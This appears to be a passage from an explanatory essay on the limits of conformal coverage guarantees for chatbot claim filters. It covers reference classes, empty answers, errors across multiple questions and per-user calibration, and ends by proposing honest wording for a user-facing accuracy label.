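Cherian and colleagues compare adaptive levels to a weather forecaster's predictions. The forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with that forecast. However, in a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster could predict 70% every day and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a promised level is informative only if it separates reliable answers from unreliable ones.

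### The reference-class problem

Suppose the man wrote in Welsh, and the operator has measured a single threshold's coverage in four groups that contain his question.

| Group | Coverage |
|---|---|
| All questions | 90% |
| Health questions | 87% |
| Questions about drug interactions | 81% |
| Questions in Welsh | 93% |

All four figures are correct, but they can't all be the probability that his answer is free of errors. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

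According to *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with adequate statistics. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates his approach with Eric, a patient with jaundice. If the appropriate class is all patients with jaundice, the rate among them becomes our degree of belief about Eric.

Under Reichenbach's rule, we would use the figure for drug interactions rather than the one for all health questions. The rule doesn't settle whether to use the figure for drug interactions or the one for Welsh, because neither group contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) uses this kind of case to define the problem, with someone who belongs to two such classes with different rates.

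Welsh questions about drug interactions are a narrower group, but the operator may have only three checked answers to them. The operator can infer little about this group from the other figures. If the group makes up a tenth of the Welsh questions, its coverage could be as low as 30% even though coverage on all Welsh questions is 93%.

More data wouldn't give the man an individual probability. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that we can't measure individual probabilities, only averages over large enough classes. These averages can show that a model is wrong, but they can't confirm the probability it gives for one person. And once the chatbot has written the answer, each claim in it is either true or false.

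*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem isn't really a problem, because we can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets we care about. This is a good argument for group calibration. If the operator brings coverage to 90% on both drug interactions and Welsh questions, the man gets the same figure from either group and doesn't have to choose between them. The problem remains for groups that the operator didn't list, including Welsh questions about drug interactions.

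*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) defends frequencies differently, by citing the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability has a reference-class problem. The paper separates the metaphysical problem of whether a correct class exists from the epistemological problem of whether we can find out which class it is. Its own version of frequentism uses physical theory to try to solve the metaphysical problem. The man faces the epistemological problem, which Hájek thinks will always remain.

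*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that calibration within groups can't establish what a score means for an individual. If we could identify the right class for each person, we could look up that class's rate and wouldn't need to calibrate within groups to interpret the score. Otherwise, we still don't know what the score means for that person, even after calibrating within groups.

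I think the objection refutes the label "90% guaranteed" as the man understands it, but not the operator's claim about a group. A group's rate is useful evidence for him if he knows of nothing relevant that sets his question apart. If he mentioned a rare kidney disease, that sets his question apart, so the rate for all questions about drug interactions is a weaker guide.

### Coverage among answers with text

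Empty answers count as correct, so if half of all answers are empty and overall coverage is 90%, all the failures are in the other half, where coverage is only

(90% − 50%) / 50% = 80%.

If 90% of all answers, including empty ones, contain no false claims, but only a fifth have any text, then half of the answers with text contain a false claim. If only a tenth have text, all of those contain one.

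*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports gaps of this kind for GPT-4o-mini at a 95% target. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, but only 10.8% of answers had any text, and 78.5% of those were fully supported. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 96.4% of answers had no unsupported claims, but only 9.7% had any text, and 71.7% of those were fully supported.

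The published rates for answers with text may even be too high. Dividing the overall failure rates by the shares of answers with text gives failure rates of about 74% for HotpotQA and 63% for Natural Questions. The published figures are probably averages of each split's rate, so splits with a lenient threshold count no more than the others, even though they produce more text and more errors. A split of 30 test questions has only about three answers with text.

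With GPT-6 Luna, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* reports better results on Natural Questions at the same target. After filtering, about 17% of answers still had text, and 89% of those were fully supported, compared with 65% of unfiltered answers. The 89% is still lower than a reader would expect from "95%". Some of the improvement may come from easier questions remaining after filtering, since answers to hard ones are more likely to end up empty.

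Even pointwise coverage, which no useful method can guarantee, wouldn't ensure that the text a user sees is usually correct. Suppose that whenever a user asks a particular question, the answer is empty 80% of the time, correct 10% and wrong 10%. Coverage on that exact question is 90%, because an empty answer contains no errors. If the user keeps asking until some text appears, that text contains an error half of the time.

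Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to guarantee the rate among answers that users see. They note that earlier work limited the chance that a model answers and is wrong. Since users can see whether it answered, the chance that an answer is correct once given is more useful. Their method makes the model say "I don't know" when its uncertainty is above a threshold, and they bound this chance with Bayes' rule:

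P(correct | answers) = P(answers | correct) × P(correct) / P(answers).

Suppose the model answers at most 51% of questions, gives at least 75% of the correct answers it could have given, and was correct on 60 of 100 calibration questions. The lower bound on the share of its given answers that are correct is then 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.51, or about 88%.

But the calculation treats the model's accuracy as exactly 60%, which is an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. If the true accuracy is 55%, the bound is 81%. Xu and colleagues also took the 75% from the calibration data, but an ordinary conformal guarantee requires a level fixed in advance, so their proof doesn't establish the guarantee as stated. In a test with Gemma 3 4B on simple factual questions, the accuracy of the answers given was above the bound at a wide range of thresholds.

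### Conditioning on selection

Looking only at answers with text means selecting cases after seeing the data. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites another example of such selection, from drug discovery. The permitted error rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets that made a compound look promising were wrong.

Jin and Ren want coverage to hold among the selected cases:

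P(the set contains the right answer | the case is selected) ≥ 1 − α.

The method swaps each calibration case with the new case and reruns the selection rule. If the rule would now select the calibration case, that case joins a "reference set". If the selection depends on the new case's unknown outcome, the method repeats this for every possible outcome. Given the selection, the new case is exchangeable with the cases in the reference set, so the usual ranking argument works with a threshold based on those cases alone. The selection rule can be complicated, but it can't depend on the order of the calibration cases.

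If the selection rule depends only on the case itself, the reference set is the calibration cases that pass the same test, as with group thresholds. The swap matters when selection depends on other cases, as when a laboratory picks the ten compounds with the highest predicted activity.

An older measure, the false coverage rate, is the expected share of selected cases whose prediction sets miss the right answer. It doesn't help one user. When there is only one new case, a miss counts only if that case is selected, so any method with marginal coverage already controls the rate.

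Jin and Ren's method is for prediction sets, and applying it to claim filters isn't straightforward. An operator could select answers with at least one claim scoring above 0.7 and calibrate on answers that pass the same test. But the threshold from that calibration could remove every claim from some of the selected answers, and these empty answers would again count as correct. Suppose 500 answers pass, of which 100 end up empty and 50 contain an error. Coverage is then 90% among all 500 but 87.5% among the 400 that still have text.

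Users also choose which answers to act on. If a user acts only on answers that tell him what he hoped to hear, the error rate among those answers may be higher. The operator can't correct for this because it doesn't know how he chooses.

### Ten questions from one person

If ten answers are independent and each has a 90% chance of being error-free, the chance that all ten are error-free is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0%, if exactly one always has an error, to 90%, if either all or none of them have errors. In every case, the expected number of answers with an error is one.

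A user's questions are usually related, so failures tend to be concentrated among particular users. In the first section's example, coverage was 94% on familiar subjects and 54% on obscure ones, which made up a tenth of the prompts. Suppose each user asks ten questions, either all on familiar subjects or all on obscure ones, and answers within each group fail independently.

| Users | Average answers with an error | Chance that all ten are correct |
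|---|---|---|
| Ask about familiar subjects | 0.6 | 54% |
| Ask about obscure subjects | 4.6 | 0.2% |

Across all users, the chance that ten answers are all correct is about 48%, higher than the 35% it would be if errors were independent. But someone with a rare disease who asks ten questions about it will almost certainly receive at least one false claim.

An operator who wants all ten answers to be correct at least 90% of the time could set a 99% target for each one. The chance of at least one wrong answer would then be at most 10%, regardless of how the failures are related. This works only if the 99% rate holds for that user's questions, and the higher target would make the filter delete much more text.

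### Treating users as the sampled units

Calibration data may also include several questions from the same person. These tend to resemble each other, so a pool of questions from many people may not be exchangeable with a new person's question. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies the same problem in medical databases with several observations per patient. One solution it proposes is to draw a single observation from each patient and calibrate on those.

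Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the observations but give each group (here, each user) the same total weight. Suppose 20 users supplied 100 calibration questions, with 81 from one user and one from each of the others. Ordinary calibration gives the user with 81 questions 81% of the influence on the threshold. Their method gives each of the 20 users 1/21 of the weight and reserves the last 1/21 for the new user, whose score it treats as infinite.

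The guarantee covers a new user's question, but only on average across users. It requires the users to be exchangeable and each user's questions to be exchangeable with one another. At a 90% target, the method needs at least nine users, so even 1,000 checked answers from eight users aren't enough.

Lee and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for data with repeated measurements, which comes closer to what the man wants to know. In claim filtering, a repeated measurement could be a second response to the same prompt. If responses to a prompt fail at rate p, two independent responses both fail with probability p². The operator can check two responses to each calibration prompt and set the threshold so that both fail at most 1% of the time. The average of p² across prompts is then at most 1%, the square of a 10% error level.

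The guarantee for p² limits how many prompts can have very high failure rates, without anyone having to specify groups of prompts. An average failure rate of 10% allows up to 20% of prompts to fail more than half the time, while the guarantee for p² allows at most 4%. This limit still averages over prompts and calibration sets, so it doesn't identify which prompts fail that often.

The stronger guarantee can require a much lower overall failure rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations with an 80% target, the noise varied but the score didn't allow for it, and the method had to reduce the overall failure rate from 20% to 10%. With a better score, it reduced the rate only to 19%. The worst case is a language model that always gives the same answer to a prompt, because p is then 0 or 1 and equals p². The guarantee would then require 99% coverage overall.

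A service may also have a few checked answers from a returning user. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) uses half of a group's earlier observations to adapt the scores to that group and the other half for calibration. If the user had six checked answers, three would go to each task. The guarantee still averages over users, so it doesn't ensure 90% coverage on this user's own questions.

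The method also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to what its observations are like, and that observations within a group are independent. Data from chatbot users could easily violate both assumptions. People with complicated illnesses may ask more questions than others, and a follow-up question depends on the previous answer.

### What to tell the user

A statement shown to users should include these facts:

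- what counts as a correct answer and who checked it
- which questions the rate covers, and when people asked them
- how many answers were empty, and the rate among those with text
- that the rate is for one answer, not for a whole conversation
- that the filter can delete true claims, including warnings
- that the rate isn't the probability for this particular answer.

A misleading label would be:

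> This answer is guaranteed to be 90% accurate.

It could mean that 90% of the claims are true, and it implies that the operator has assessed this answer individually. An accurate version, with invented figures, would be:

> In September we tested this system on 400 questions about medicines, picked at random from those our users asked. Pharmacists found no false statements in 90% of the filtered answers, but that includes the half that were blank. Of the 200 with text, 160 (80%) had no false statements. These rates are for single answers, so the chance of an error somewhere in a long conversation is higher. The system can also remove true information, including warnings. We don't know the chance of an error in your particular answer.

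A claim filter's conformal guarantee doesn't separately cover the answers that still have text after filtering, so this version reports test results for them. With 200 such answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 85%.
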